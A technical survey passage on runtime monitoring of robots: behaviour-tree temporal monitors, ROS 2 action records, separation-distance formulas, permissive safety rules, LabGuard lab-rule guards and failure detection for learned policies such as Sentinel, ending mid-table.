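Temporal behaviour trees use the same structure for monitoring. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) replaces the actions in the leaves with temporal formulas, mostly in STL, that describe what each step should look like in the trace. Its main example is a drone landing on a ship. The drone flies to a position near the ship, holds that position, moves above the touchdown point and descends. The leaf for holding the position might require that the drone at some point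 stays diagonally behind the ship for five seconds.

A sequence node holds for a recorded run if somebody could cut the run in two so that the first part satisfies the first child and the second part satisfies the second child. Its robustness value is

max over all cuts of min(value of the first part, value of the second part).

Suppose the kit-carrying robot first has to get within 0.2 metres of a rack, to pick up the kit, and then within 0.5 metres of station B. An invented run has four readings:

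| Reading | Rack (m) | 0.2 minus distance | Station B (m) | 0.5 minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −3.8 | 14 | −13.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12 | −11.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | −5.8 | 6 | −5.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | −11.8 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

A cut after reading 1 gives min(−3.8, +0.4) = −3.8. Cuts after readings 2 and 3 both give min(−0.1, +0.4) = −0.1. The highest value is −0.1, so the run violates the specification. The division also shows where the run failed. The robot stopped 0.1 metres too far from the rack, then reached station B with 0.4 metres to spare.

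In the landing example, the same method can show that the drone reached its position beside the ship but failed to hold it. The exact computation can take time proportional to the cube of the trace's length, which is too slow for flights with hundreds of samples per second. Schirmer speeds it up by skipping samples and approximating.

Knowing which part failed doesn't always explain why. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) computes the smallest change that would have made a failed run satisfy its specification. In one landing, the drone seemed to reach the required diagonal position but was slightly off. The repair moved that stretch of the path towards the correct line and left the rest unchanged. Repairing this trace of 1,014 entries took less than 30 seconds, compared with over 2,000 seconds for the straightforward method. The repaired run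 always has the same length as the original, so the method can't help if the robot needed more time.

Time limits for parts of a task are hard to define. If a task's first event must happen within 10 steps and its second within another 10, the second event should come by step 20. Schirmer points out that, under the original definition of the timeout node, a 30-step run with the events at steps 9 and 25 passed. The run could be split at step 20, and the idle steps between the first event and the split did not count towards the limit. His revised definition requires each part of the run to be no longer than its limit. A log that continues after the task is over then fails too, unless the tree has a further part to cover the remainder.

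The methods above work on recorded runs. Schirmer leaves monitoring during the run as an open problem, because it is hard to tell when one part of a task has ended. For example, the specification might be "reach the rack at some point, then keep the kit level". Once the robot has reached the rack, the monitor could move on to the second part. But if the kit then tilts, the run might still comply, because the second part may not have to begin until later. In the worst case, the monitor has to track every point where the first part could end and the second begin.

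Schirmer suggests two ways to simplify this. The monitor can move on as soon as a part is satisfied, which is quick but means it cannot return to an earlier part. Alternatively, the controller can signal to the monitor which node is active, so the monitor relies on the robot's own report of its activity.

### Goal achieved, time out and wrong progress

A monitor can also check each of the robot's skills, such as taking off or following a path, separately. *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (Molina, Santamaria and Carrera, 2021) presents a ROS library in which the program for each skill contains its own monitoring functions and publishes the cause when the skill stops. Three of the possible causes concern the task directly, and each requires different evidence.

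Checking for "goal achieved" requires a description of the goal and a measurement to compare with it. A path-following skill achieves its goal when the robot reaches the end of the path, so the check depends on the position estimate and on how close to the end counts as arrival. Some skills, such as visual recognition, never achieve a goal in this sense because they maintain a state or repeat an activity.

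"Time out" requires only a clock and a maximum duration, which the programmer sets for each skill. It is the easiest of the three to check, but it is detected late and doesn't show whether the robot is, for example, waiting for a forklift or has a broken wheel.

A monitor can report "wrong progress" much earlier, but it needs to know how the robot's state should change, for example that the distance to the destination should shrink. Molina and colleagues give the example of a robot moving in the opposite direction to the one expected, and note that this assumes there are no obstacles. If a pallet blocks the way, a robot that backs up to go around it looks the same as one that is lost. Wrong progress is therefore only a prediction of failure. If the program stops the robot on this evidence, a delivery that might still have arrived in time will fail.

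The library also has causes for unsuitable surroundings (such as poor light for visual recognition), crashed or frozen software and a request to stop. These help a supervisor decide what to do next, because a restart may help when a program has frozen but will not help visual recognition in the dark.

For missions with several steps, progress can also mean the number of steps left. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system for groups of robots that uses a state machine to track each mission. It shows an operator what remains, such as three tasks, and predicts whether the current course will complete the mission. This works when the steps are known in advance. When progress is hard to express as a formula, developers instead train detectors such as *RoboMonitor* (2026), which caught 15 of 18 failures in trials with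 a real packing robot.

### Following a task through ROS 2 actions

On a robot that runs ROS 2, much of the evidence for these outcomes already passes between programs. Driving to station B is an action, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando's extension of ROSMonitoring, the one that kept the gripper shut during the drive, turns the messages of an action into a record of its course. The monitor labels each message with the step it belongs to. For one delivery the record might run as follows:

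1. The client requests the goal "drive to station B".
2. The server accepts it.
3. The server sends feedback while the robot drives, and status updates that list this goal among the active ones.
4. The client requests the result.
5. The server answers that the goal has succeeded, or that it ended by being aborted or cancelled.

With this record, an engineer could write the task property "every accepted delivery goal succeeds within 600 seconds". If the feedback includes the remaining distance, another property could detect wrong progress. Paltrinieri and Ferrando didn't test properties of this kind, so their experiments don't show how well the extension detects failed tasks. Checking a deadline also requires a clock that runs independently of the messages. If the server crashed and stopped sending messages, a monitor that runs only when one arrives would never detect that the 600 seconds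 had passed.

The record also affects how a monitor can intervene. Before the server accepts a goal, the monitor can reject the request. After that, withholding feedback hides the robot's progress from the client but doesn't stop the robot, so the monitor has to send a cancellation for that goal. If the final result violates the property, the monitor replaces it with "aborted". The client's log may then show an aborted delivery even though the kit is at station B.

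### The robot's own report and independent evidence

Even an unaltered "succeeded" comes from the software whose work the monitor is supposed to check. Many task monitors rely on this kind of self-report. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' examples, a robot searches three locations for apples and oranges, and the statement "found" is true whenever the robot reports a find. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a survey drone whose behaviour tree finishes by checking that its camera-tracking node returned success. If the camera software mistook a tarpaulin for the target, the node and the tree would both return success, and a monitor that read either status would report success too.

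A sensor outside the robot's control software can catch some of these errors. Suppose station B has a scale that registers whether a kit is on it:

| What happened | Robot's report | Scale at B |
|---|---|---|
| The robot put the right kit on the scale | success | kit present |
| The kit fell off on the way, and the gripper opened at B | success | nothing |
| The robot misjudged its position and left the kit at station C | success | nothing |
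| The robot delivered the wrong kit, of the same weight | success | kit present |
| The robot put the right kit on the scale, then its software crashed | none | kit present |

The scale corrects the robot's report in the second, third and fifth cases, but not in the fourth, for which the factory would need something like a barcode reader. The scale also costs money, covers only one station and can break. Adding a second program that reads the robot's own camera or position estimate is cheaper but helps less, because if the position estimate has drifted by two metres, both programs will place the robot at station B.

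*Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for tasks with time requirements, defines every timed event by a fixed threshold on the physical state instead of relying on the robot's report, and checks the time limits against the logged time of the event. Before evaluating any robot policy, *Roboclock* also tested the monitors themselves on deliberately invalid traces, with actions that came too early or too late, missing events, interrupted contact or a unit counted twice. Each trace had to produce the intended outcome. A factory could test the delivery monitor in the same way, using a run in which the gripper opens at station B with nothing in it.

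### When the plan works and the mission fails

Sometimes no sensor can observe success directly. If a drone searches a field for a missing person and finds nobody, either the person isn't there or the drone missed them. In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues call a mission failure that the user can't detect a "silent mission failure".

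Such failures are possible even when software has proved the plan correct. The planner works with a simplified world, in which the field is a grid of cells and the drone has searched a cell once it has been there and taken a photo. It guarantees that

A ⇒ G,

where A stands for the assumptions in the simplified world and G for the goal in the simplified world. The user cares about the real field, so two further statements must hold. The real conditions must make A true, and reaching G must amount to reaching the real goal. If the drone is tilted when it takes a photo, part of the cell may lie outside the picture. The plan still counts the cell as searched, and after the last cell it reports that the person isn't there.

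Zudaire and colleagues monitor the assumptions instead of the unobservable goal. They use stream runtime verification, in which a monitor computes new sequences of values from the incoming ones, such as a smoothed position or the depth of an intrusion into a no-fly zone. This gives a supervisor more than a yes or no, and engineers can calculate in advance how much memory the monitor will need. For the search mission, the monitor checks that whenever the drone is taking a photo,

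- it is higher than 8 metres;
- it is less than 1 metre from the target position;
- its roll and pitch (sideways and forward tilt) are below 0.0523 radians, about 3 degrees.

If any of these conditions fails, the monitor records the values for later analysis. A violation means that "nobody found" is inconclusive for that cell, and the searchers can send the drone back. It doesn't prove that the drone missed the person, who may have been in the middle of the picture.

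If these conditions are wrong, the monitor's verdicts can be wrong too. The simplified code in the paper compares the signed tilt with the limit, so a drone that tilts 20 degrees in the negative direction would pass unless the smoothing function, which the paper doesn't print, corrects for this. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, a longer account of the same work by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, gives a version that uses the absolute value of the tilt but requires only a height above 0, so a drone flying just above the ground would pass. Testing the conditions on deliberately invalid traces, like those in *Roboclock*, would expose both problems.

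For the search mission, the team flew a small real drone at 8.5 metres over a grid of 116 cells, each 4 metres square. The monitor used about 13.4 megabytes of memory. It found violations of the assumptions in the flight data, but only after the flights, so these tests don't show that it could have warned anyone in time. The team also doesn't report a true positive rate or false alarm rate, so it's unclear how many bad photos the monitor would miss.

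The monitor gave warnings during flight only in simulation. A simulated fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three locations, A, B and C, while the team gradually increased the wind. The monitor contained a simplified model of the aircraft and its guidance software, which it used to simulate the next stretch of flight. On the second trip from A to B, it predicted that the aircraft would miss its target by more than 100 metres, and the software recalculated the route until it found one that would reach the target. The monitor also adjusted the airspeed to compensate for the wind. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong for a new route or a change of airspeed to work, and the aircraft received the command to return to its launch point.

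In another simulation, the team built the predictions into the plan. The aircraft was to try again at once if it was about to pass too far from the centre of a location, skip to the next location if it was about to miss one altogether, and abort the mission if it was drifting too far off course. Flying from C to A against a strong headwind, the aircraft skipped A and went to B, then aborted the mission on the way back to C and returned. The revised plan allowed this, so a monitor for that plan would report no violation, but a monitor for the original order of visits would report that the aircraft had missed A.

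## How is behaviour monitored, whatever the task?

In the 2020 edition of the ARIAC robotics competition, a team's software could drive its robot into a simulated worker and still get the highest score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had organised the competition, which takes place in simulation, since 2017. Each team programs a robot that hangs from an overhead frame to collect parts from shelves, bins and a conveyor belt and place them in trays on automated vehicles. The score depended on whether the parts had the right type and colour, how accurately they lay in the tray and how long the order took. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* that, apart from a few hand-coded checks, the score did not depend on how the robot filled the order. Nobody monitored the robot's distance from the workers, and the organisers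 could report a collision only after it had happened.

Ferrando and Kootbally's team added a monitor for that distance. They didn't use a fixed limit like the kit-carrying robot's 2 metres, because a fast robot needs more room than a slow one. They used a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work near people:

d_min = k_H (t₁ + t₂) + k_R t₁ + B + δ.

The formula makes sense if one imagines a person and a robot heading straight for each other, with the robot having to stop before they meet:

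- The protective system takes t₁ seconds to detect the person and signal a stop, and the robot then takes t₂ seconds to stop. A person moving at speed k_H covers k_H (t₁ + t₂) in that time.
- Until the stop signal, the robot continues at its speed k_R and covers k_R t₁.
- While braking, it covers a further distance B.
- δ is an extra margin for how far somebody may reach into the danger zone before the protective equipment reacts.

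The team set t₁ to 1.0 seconds, t₂ to 1.5 seconds, B to 0 and δ to 2.6 metres. For a person moving at 1.0 metres per second and a robot moving at 0.5, the minimum distance is

1.0 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0 + 2.6 = 5.6 metres.

The zero for B is surprising, because a robot that brakes evenly from 0.5 metres per second in 1.5 seconds still travels almost 0.4 metres. The margin of 2.6 metres more than covers this, but anyone who reuses the constants with a smaller margin should include the braking distance.

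The simulator tracked the positions and speeds of the robot and the workers, but no ROS message contained them. The team therefore wrote a node that publishes a "snapshot" 100 times a second, with both speeds and the distance between robot and person. At a combined speed of 1.5 metres per second, the distance can shrink by only 1.5 centimetres between snapshots. The formula is a safety property, so the monitor that ROSMonitoring generated accepts a run only if every snapshot satisfies it. The monitor doesn't need the competitors' source code, so the organisers could use the same one for all of them.

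In the demonstration, a sample controller brought the robot to the point of hitting a worker, and the monitor logged an error but didn't try to stop the robot. The monitor received exact positions from the simulator, which no scanner in a real factory could provide. Ferrando and colleagues report no true positive rate, false alarm rate or overhead.

The team wants to make such monitors part of the competition's score, but the minimum-distance formula would then penalise teams for violations their robots didn't cause. If the robot stands still and a worker walks at 1.0 metres per second, the minimum distance is 2.5 + 2.6 = 5.1 metres, so a worker who passes 4 metres away triggers an error. A fair score would have to count only violations during which the robot was moving.

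The formula comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), known as ISO/TS 15066, which remains published but has been marked for revision since June 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates its content, including speed and separation monitoring, the method that uses the formula. However, ISO (2025) still describes ISO 10218-2 as complementing the older specification. An engineer building this monitor today should start from the 2025 standard rather than copy the formula from a paper written in 2020.

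### From a hazard to a running monitor

The ARIAC monitor illustrates a procedure that suits most behavioural properties:

1. Someone identifies a hazard, such as the robot hitting a worker.
2. They write a rule in words that would prevent it.
3. They turn the rule into a formula about quantities that the monitor can observe.
4. Software generates a monitor from the formula, and an engineer connects it to the robot's data.
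5. The designer decides what should happen when the robot violates the rule.

None of these steps depends on the robot's current goal. The hazard may also be inside the robot, such as an overheating motor or a learned policy whose successive actions are inconsistent.

Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, automate most of the work of turning a written requirement into a monitor, using three tools, including FRET and Ogma. They take one requirement through all three tools, for an electric aircraft with four rotors whose motors draw more current in strong wind. If this lasts too long, the aircraft may not have enough energy left to reach its destination. The requirement is that if a motor's current stays above a limit for 10 seconds while the wind speed is also above a limit, the current must return to its limit or below within 10 seconds.

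The engineer enters this in FRET, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that accepts a restricted form of English. Each requirement has separate fields for the condition that triggers it, the component it applies to, the time allowed and the required response. FRET shows what the requirement means in words and diagrams, and the engineer can try it out in a simulator. FRET then translates the requirement into a temporal logic with time limits. The version for monitoring refers only to the past, so the monitor can evaluate it without waiting for future observations. In effect, the monitor checks at each step whether the condition became true 10 seconds ago and the current has stayed too high ever since.

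Ogma translates the formula into Copilot, a language for monitors that work on streams of values. Copilot's compiler turns this into C code that always finishes within a predictable time. Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node that runs the code. This node subscribes to the motor current and wind speed, reruns the monitor whenever a new value arrives, and publishes a message if the aircraft violates the requirement. A separate node writes violations to the log. The engineer only has to supply a file listing the ROS topic for each quantity.

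The published message is empty, so a supervisor can tell from its arrival which requirement the aircraft violated, but not how high the current was. Perez and colleagues plan to add the values and the time to the message.

The monitors can also measure durations incorrectly, because FRET defines "for 10 seconds" by counting time steps, but the generated node takes a step whenever a message arrives. If the current and the wind speed each arrive once a second, the monitor takes two steps per second, and a "10-second" period could end after five seconds. Perez and colleagues list running the monitors on a fixed clock as future work.

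A generated monitor also checks a requirement correctly only if its formula matches that requirement. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, generate monitors for a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. The written requirement is that the rover should inspect each point unless the radiation there is high ("red"). The formula requires the rover to return to the entrance if the radiation is red or orange (medium). This stricter rule may well be better, but if the rover carried on at medium radiation, the monitor would report a violation even though the written requirement allows it.

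### Rules that still let the robot work

A parked robot passes most safety monitors because it never drives too fast, enters a forbidden zone or tips over its load. The exceptions are monitors like the ARIAC monitor, which people can set off by approaching the robot. If a monitor can intervene, a designer who considers only safety may end up with rules that keep the robot parked.

The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, searches for rules that are both safe and permissive, meaning that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* gives the example of a mobile robot, which must always be able to get back to a speed above zero.

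The method begins with a systematic hazard analysis. Each hazard leads to an invariant, a condition that must always hold. SMOF then identifies the warning states, which the robot must pass through before it can violate the invariant. For each warning state, it tries interventions such as braking, and a model checker tests whether the resulting rules are safe and permissive.

Suppose the kit-carrying robot must never be moving when somebody is within 2 metres, and the monitor distinguishes three ranges of distance. A set of rules might then look like this:

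| Nearest person | Robot stopped | Robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| over 3 m | no intervention | no intervention |
| 2 to 3 m | keep the brakes on | brake |
| under 2 m | keep the brakes on | invariant violated |

The robot must not start even when the person is between 2 and 3 metres away, because the person might step closer at the same moment. The rules are permissive because the robot can drive on once the person has moved beyond 3 metres. If the monitor could only cut the power permanently, as some older monitors do, the rules would be just as safe, but the robot could never drive again after the first time a person came within 3 metres.

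The result also depends on the table's assumption that the robot can stop before a person 3 metres away comes within 2 metres. With the reaction and stopping times from ARIAC, a person walking at 1.0 metres per second would cover 2.5 metres before the robot stopped, so the warning zone would have to be much wider.

Sometimes the search finds no satisfactory rules. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes a Kuka manufacturing robot with an arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform is moving faster than a set limit. With braking as the only intervention, SMOF found rules that were safe but not permissive, because a monitor that can't prevent the arm from extending has to keep the platform slow at all times. Adding a second intervention solved the problem. For example, locking the arm in place would let the platform drive fast with the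 arm folded.

According to Masson, when the search fails, the permissiveness requirement is often the cause. Her thesis adds three tools for such cases. The first diagnoses the problem by showing which movements the rules make impossible, and the second suggests new interventions. The third lets engineers require only the functions the robot needs. A robot that measures runway lamps, for example, need not be able to reach every speed in every situation.

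Permissiveness means that the robot can get back to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In an aisle where somebody is always within 3 metres, the kit-carrying robot would never move, although its rules are permissive. The rules also can't make up for poor sensors. Masson recalls a security robot that drove into a toddler in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen over, and the robot didn't detect him. A monitor using the same sensors would have remained in the state "over 3 m".

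### Two rules for a battery

Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, tested behavioural monitors on a service robot that has to drive to a given location. If the battery falls below 30%, the robot's behaviour tree should send it to a charging station, and once the battery is full it should resume the drive. The team monitored two rules:

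- **Floor rule:** the battery reading never falls below 20%.
- **Recharge rule:** whenever the reading is 30% or less while the robot is driving to its destination, the robot eventually sets off for the charging station.

The gap between 30% and 20% reflects the team's assumption that a tenth of the battery is enough to reach the station from anywhere.

No finite run can violate the recharge rule as worded, so the team replaced "eventually" with a limit of θ ticks. A tick is the signal that repeatedly activates the behaviour tree, and the user chooses θ. When the monitor detects a low reading during a drive, it sets a timer to θ and lowers it by one at each tick. The command to drive to the charging station resets the monitor. If the timer reaches zero before that command, the robot has violated the rule.

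The team then caused violations on purpose:

| Fault | Robot | Rule violated |
|---|---|---|
| The team set the battery level to 10% | simulated | floor |
| A bug made the battery check succeed whenever the level was above 20% | simulated | recharge |
| A person with a joypad kept driving the robot away from the charging station | real | floor |

The monitors detected all three violations. In their companion paper, *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors*, Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) add that they set the battery to 25% for the test with the bug, and the robot kept driving to its destination. A floor monitor would have raised no alarm at that point, but the recharge monitor detected the bug while the robot still had some charge left.

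In the joypad test, by contrast, the robot set off for the charging station, which was enough to satisfy the recharge rule, but the person kept moving it elsewhere. The floor monitor raised the alarm when the battery reading reached 19%. To detect the interference earlier, the team would have needed a rule that the robot must get closer to the station, which is much like monitoring progress on a task.

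These were demonstrations with one planted fault each, so they don't show how often the monitors would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. The papers don't give the value of θ. If θ is too small, the monitor will report robots that were about to set off, and if it is too large, the alarm won't come until the battery is nearly empty.

### Warn, block or take over

The battery monitors only warn the user. A warning is enough when a person has time to respond, as when the battery has just fallen below 30%, but not when the robot is about to hit someone.

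A monitor can also block an action, as ROSMonitoring did when it kept the gripper shut during a drive. This works when the violation would result from a command that the monitor can intercept. Blocking may not be enough to enforce the separation rule in ARIAC, because a person may walk towards a robot that has received no new command. Blocking messages won't slow that robot down, so it needs a stop command.

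In run-time assurance, a trusted controller takes over. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, describe the design in ASTM F3269-21, an aviation standard. It has four main parts:

- a complex function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft;
- one or more simpler recovery functions, such as one that turns the aircraft round;
- a safety monitor that checks the properties;
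- a switch that hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects a violation.

The recovery function must be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that its developers met an acceptable level of rigour. Nobody has to prove the neural network correct, but the recovery function has to work whenever the monitor hands over to it, so the monitor must switch early enough. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards a geofence, a virtual boundary it must stay inside. If the recovery function needs 4 seconds to turn the drone round, the monitor has to switch at least 60 metres before the boundary, plus an allowance for position errors.

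Schirmer, Torens and colleagues sort the properties worth monitoring on an aircraft into five levels. The examples here are theirs or follow their descriptions:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | The lidar (a laser distance sensor) produces a value every second |
| System | Position estimates from different sensors agree |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altitude increases within 3 seconds |
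| Mission | The aircraft carries goods from A to B and stays 200 metres away from C |
| Operation | The aircraft stays inside the geofence |

Only the mission level depends on the current goal, so the properties at the other levels are behavioural. Violations at different levels also need different responses. If the lidar misses a reading, the aircraft may be able to use another sensor, but a geofence violation often requires an emergency procedure.

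A behavioural property can still require the aircraft to achieve something. One of the flight rules for NASA's experimental aircraft SwiftUAS is

always (takeoff command ⇒ eventually within 40 s (altitude ≥ 600 ft)).

This rule applies to every flight, wherever the aircraft is going.

### What monitoring costs

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues timed their simulated inspection rover's journey with and without monitors, averaged over 30 runs, and found the difference negligible. But the monitors only observed and reported.

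Enforcement can add little time even when the percentage increase is large. Luckcuck and colleagues cite RoboSC, a tool that generates controllers to enforce requirements on ROS nodes. It makes the average controller cycle about 957% longer, an increase of only 33.5 microseconds. The percentage is large because the original cycle was so short, which these figures imply was about 3.5 microseconds.

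The separation formula gives a better way to judge a delay. If the monitor is part of the protective system, its delay adds to t₁, during which both the person and the robot keep moving. At 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second, they approach each other at 1.5 metres per second:

| Added delay | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| 33.5 microseconds (RoboSC) | 0.05 mm |
| 8 milliseconds (upper end of the delay per action in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's benchmark) | 12 mm |
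| 1 second (a sensor that reports once per second, at worst) | 1.5 m |

A slow sensor can therefore matter much more than the monitor's own computation. The calculation also has to use the monitor's longest running time rather than its average. If a monitor usually takes 1 millisecond but occasionally takes half a second, the robot needs an extra 0.75 metres. Copilot's predictable running time helps here, even though its generated ROS node reruns every monitor whenever any input arrives. Monitors can also be moved off the robot's main computer. Perez and colleagues describe how researchers put monitors for Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, on a separate programmable chip.

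Instrumentation also takes engineering time. The inspection rover's decision-making software did not publish its belief about which point it had reached, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to make it do so before the monitors could use that information.

### Turning written laboratory rules into guards

Many workplaces already have safety rules in writing. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, try to turn those of chemistry laboratories into monitors automatically. A language model translates each rule into six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, they are:

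| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions to check | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination contains no incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

Software compiles the fields into a guard, a monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Before the robot pours something, for example, the guard looks up what both containers hold, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. The language model runs beforehand and takes no part in controlling the robot.

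The team trained the translator on rules from laboratory manuals, official hazard statements, chemical references and instructions written by experts. They collected 203 rules and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. The translator was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applies to, even for kinds of sources it hadn't seen in training. But it reproduced the annotators' exact condition in only 23% of those cases. Some mismatches may be harmless, since different formulas can mean the same thing.

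The most informative test used 100 scripted scenarios that the team had classified in advance, 70 as unsafe and 30 as safe. The guards' own records therefore didn't decide what counted as unsafe:

| Guards based on | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| no guards | 7 | 1 |
| simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translation | 41 | 7 |
| the annotators' translation | 54 | 4 |

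LabGuard thus had a true positive rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 23%. It missed 29 unsafe scenarios. LabGuard has no suitable type of monitor for 16 of them, such as those with reactions that release heat, so no translation could have helped. The other 13 match the gap between LabGuard's translation and the annotators'. Yang and colleagues don't explain how the setup without guards caught 7 scenarios, but this result suggests that a few of LabGuard's catches may not be due to its guards.

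The paper's main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% of episodes. This is weaker evidence because it compares guards from an untrained translator with guards from the trained one, so it doesn't show what happens without guards. The safety layer also logged the unsafe events itself, and a guard built from a mistranslated rule can't log violations of that rule, so both figures may omit some unsafe events.

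The guards didn't appear to make the robot worse at its tasks. The team tested them with ACT, a learned policy, on 14 tasks in a simulated laboratory. The safety layer changed at most 0.42% of the robot's steps on any task, and average success rates rose slightly or stayed about the same on most tasks. The largest gain was on heating a liquid, from 33% to 47%, but results varied by more than 10 percentage points between repetitions, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

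Yang and colleagues also ran a pouring test that they had designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and here they did compare the full system with no safety layer at all:

| | Without safety layer | With full safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful pours | 10% | 40% |
| Rule violations per episode | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per episode | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Time per episode | 24.1 s | 27.4 s |

The main text describes the judge of this test as independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, the team counted violations by replaying each run through the same kind of compiled monitors that the guards use. This allows a comparison with the unguarded robot, though any mistake in the monitors would affect both the guarding and the counting. The success rate and the collision count are more convincing because their definitions don't refer to those monitors.

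Much of the improvement in this test may have come from the safety layer's filter, which sets fixed limits on the robot's workspace, joints and speed, rather than from the laboratory rules. The filter needs no language model, and on its own it raised the success rate to 30% and reduced violations to 0.9 per episode, more than any other single part of the system.

All of these tests took place in simulation, where the guard has an accurate record of each container's contents, fill level and temperature. In a real laboratory, people or sensors would have to keep that record up to date. If somebody pours bleach into a beaker that the record lists as empty, the guard will let the robot add the acid.

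## Which checks catch the failures of learned policies?

A distance monitor or a laboratory guard works with a learned policy as with any other controller. Checking whether the policy is succeeding at its task is harder. A policy trained from demonstrations has no equivalent of a behaviour tree's "drive to B" node, which can return failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes these policies as deep neural networks that learn by imitation. The network produces the robot's next movements directly, so an engineer has no list of steps to turn into a formula.

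The demonstrations don't provide one either. If people have steered the kit-carrying robot to station B 200 times, always passing the packing table on the left, the recordings don't show whether passing on the left is a requirement, a habit or a coincidence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* argues that demonstrations can't formally and concisely define complex tasks with several steps. Developers therefore look for indirect signs of failure, such as unfamiliar observations, contradictory movements, unusual activity inside the network or a lack of visible progress on video.

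### Unfamiliar input is not failure

Learned policies become unpredictable in situations that differ from their training data, but they sometimes still succeed. A monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's observations differ too much from those in successful runs can therefore mistake a new situation for a failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested three similarity-based monitors on two simulated robot arms that had to close the lids of a box. With familiar boxes, the monitors had false alarm rates between 2% and 5%. When the size of the box changed, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every run, whether the policy succeeded or failed.

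Unfamiliarity can still be a useful sign of failure. In another of the team's simulations, a pushing task, how similar observations were to earlier ones predicted failure quite well, but the box results show that a developer can't rely on this. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a policy can also fail when nothing in the camera image is unusual, because its successive movements don't fit together.

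### Two checks on the same runs

Agia and Sinha's team built a monitor called Sentinel, which checks for two kinds of failure. A behavioural check looks for erratic failures, in which the policy's movements are inconsistent over time. A task check looks for task-progress failures, in which the movements are consistent but don't accomplish the task, for example because the robot stands still or puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel appears to be the first system for which researchers tested both kinds of check on the same runs of learned policies and reported the results separately and together.

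Many learned policies plan a little way ahead, and the behavioural check uses this. The policies in these experiments predict 16 actions, carry out the first 4 or 8, and then predict another 16. Two successive predictions therefore overlap by 12 or 8 actions. If the run is going as expected from the policy's training, the new prediction should resemble the old one where they overlap.

Comparing one predicted sequence with the next would be misleading, because these policies choose at random among the movements they have learned. If people passed an obstacle on both sides in the demonstrations, the policy may predict left once and right the next time without anything being wrong. Sentinel therefore draws many samples from each prediction (32 or 256, depending on the task) and measures the statistical distance between the two sets. One of the distances the team used is

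D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are samples from the earlier prediction, b and b′ are samples from the later one, and E stands for the average over all pairs. The similarity of two sequences x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β),

which is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant β sets how quickly the similarity falls.

For a simple invented case, let β be 1 and reduce each sequence to a single number, −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right:

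| Earlier samples | Later samples | D |
|---|---|---|
| half left, half right | half left, half right | 0 |
| half left, half right | all right | 0.49 |
| all left | all right | 1.96 |

In the first row, two randomly chosen samples would disagree half the time, but the distance is zero because the mix hasn't changed. The second row shows a policy settling on one side, which also happens in good runs. In the third row, the policy has reversed its plan.

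Sentinel adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, so it can detect persistent jitter as well as a single large reversal. Its detection rate depends on how often the policy makes a new prediction. In the pushing task, the check caught 95% of failures when the policy carried out 8 actions between predictions, but only 61% when it carried out 2. According to the team, too little changes in two steps for the predictions to diverge.

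For the task check, Sentinel sends a VLM a video of the run so far, at about one image per second, along with a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The VLM has to write questions about the scene, answer them, assess the robot's progress and finish with "ok" or "failure". The team sent two of these requests per run. A single image was not enough in the box task, where three VLMs that received only the latest image raised false alarms in at least 93% of successful runs. In one of these runs, the VLM answered that the lids were not visible and therefore probably not folded, although the robot had closed them.

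The main results are below. Each cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false alarm rate in brackets.

| Test | Consistency check | VLM check | Alarm from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated box closing, erratic failures | 99% (6%) | 77% (9%) | 100% (13%) |
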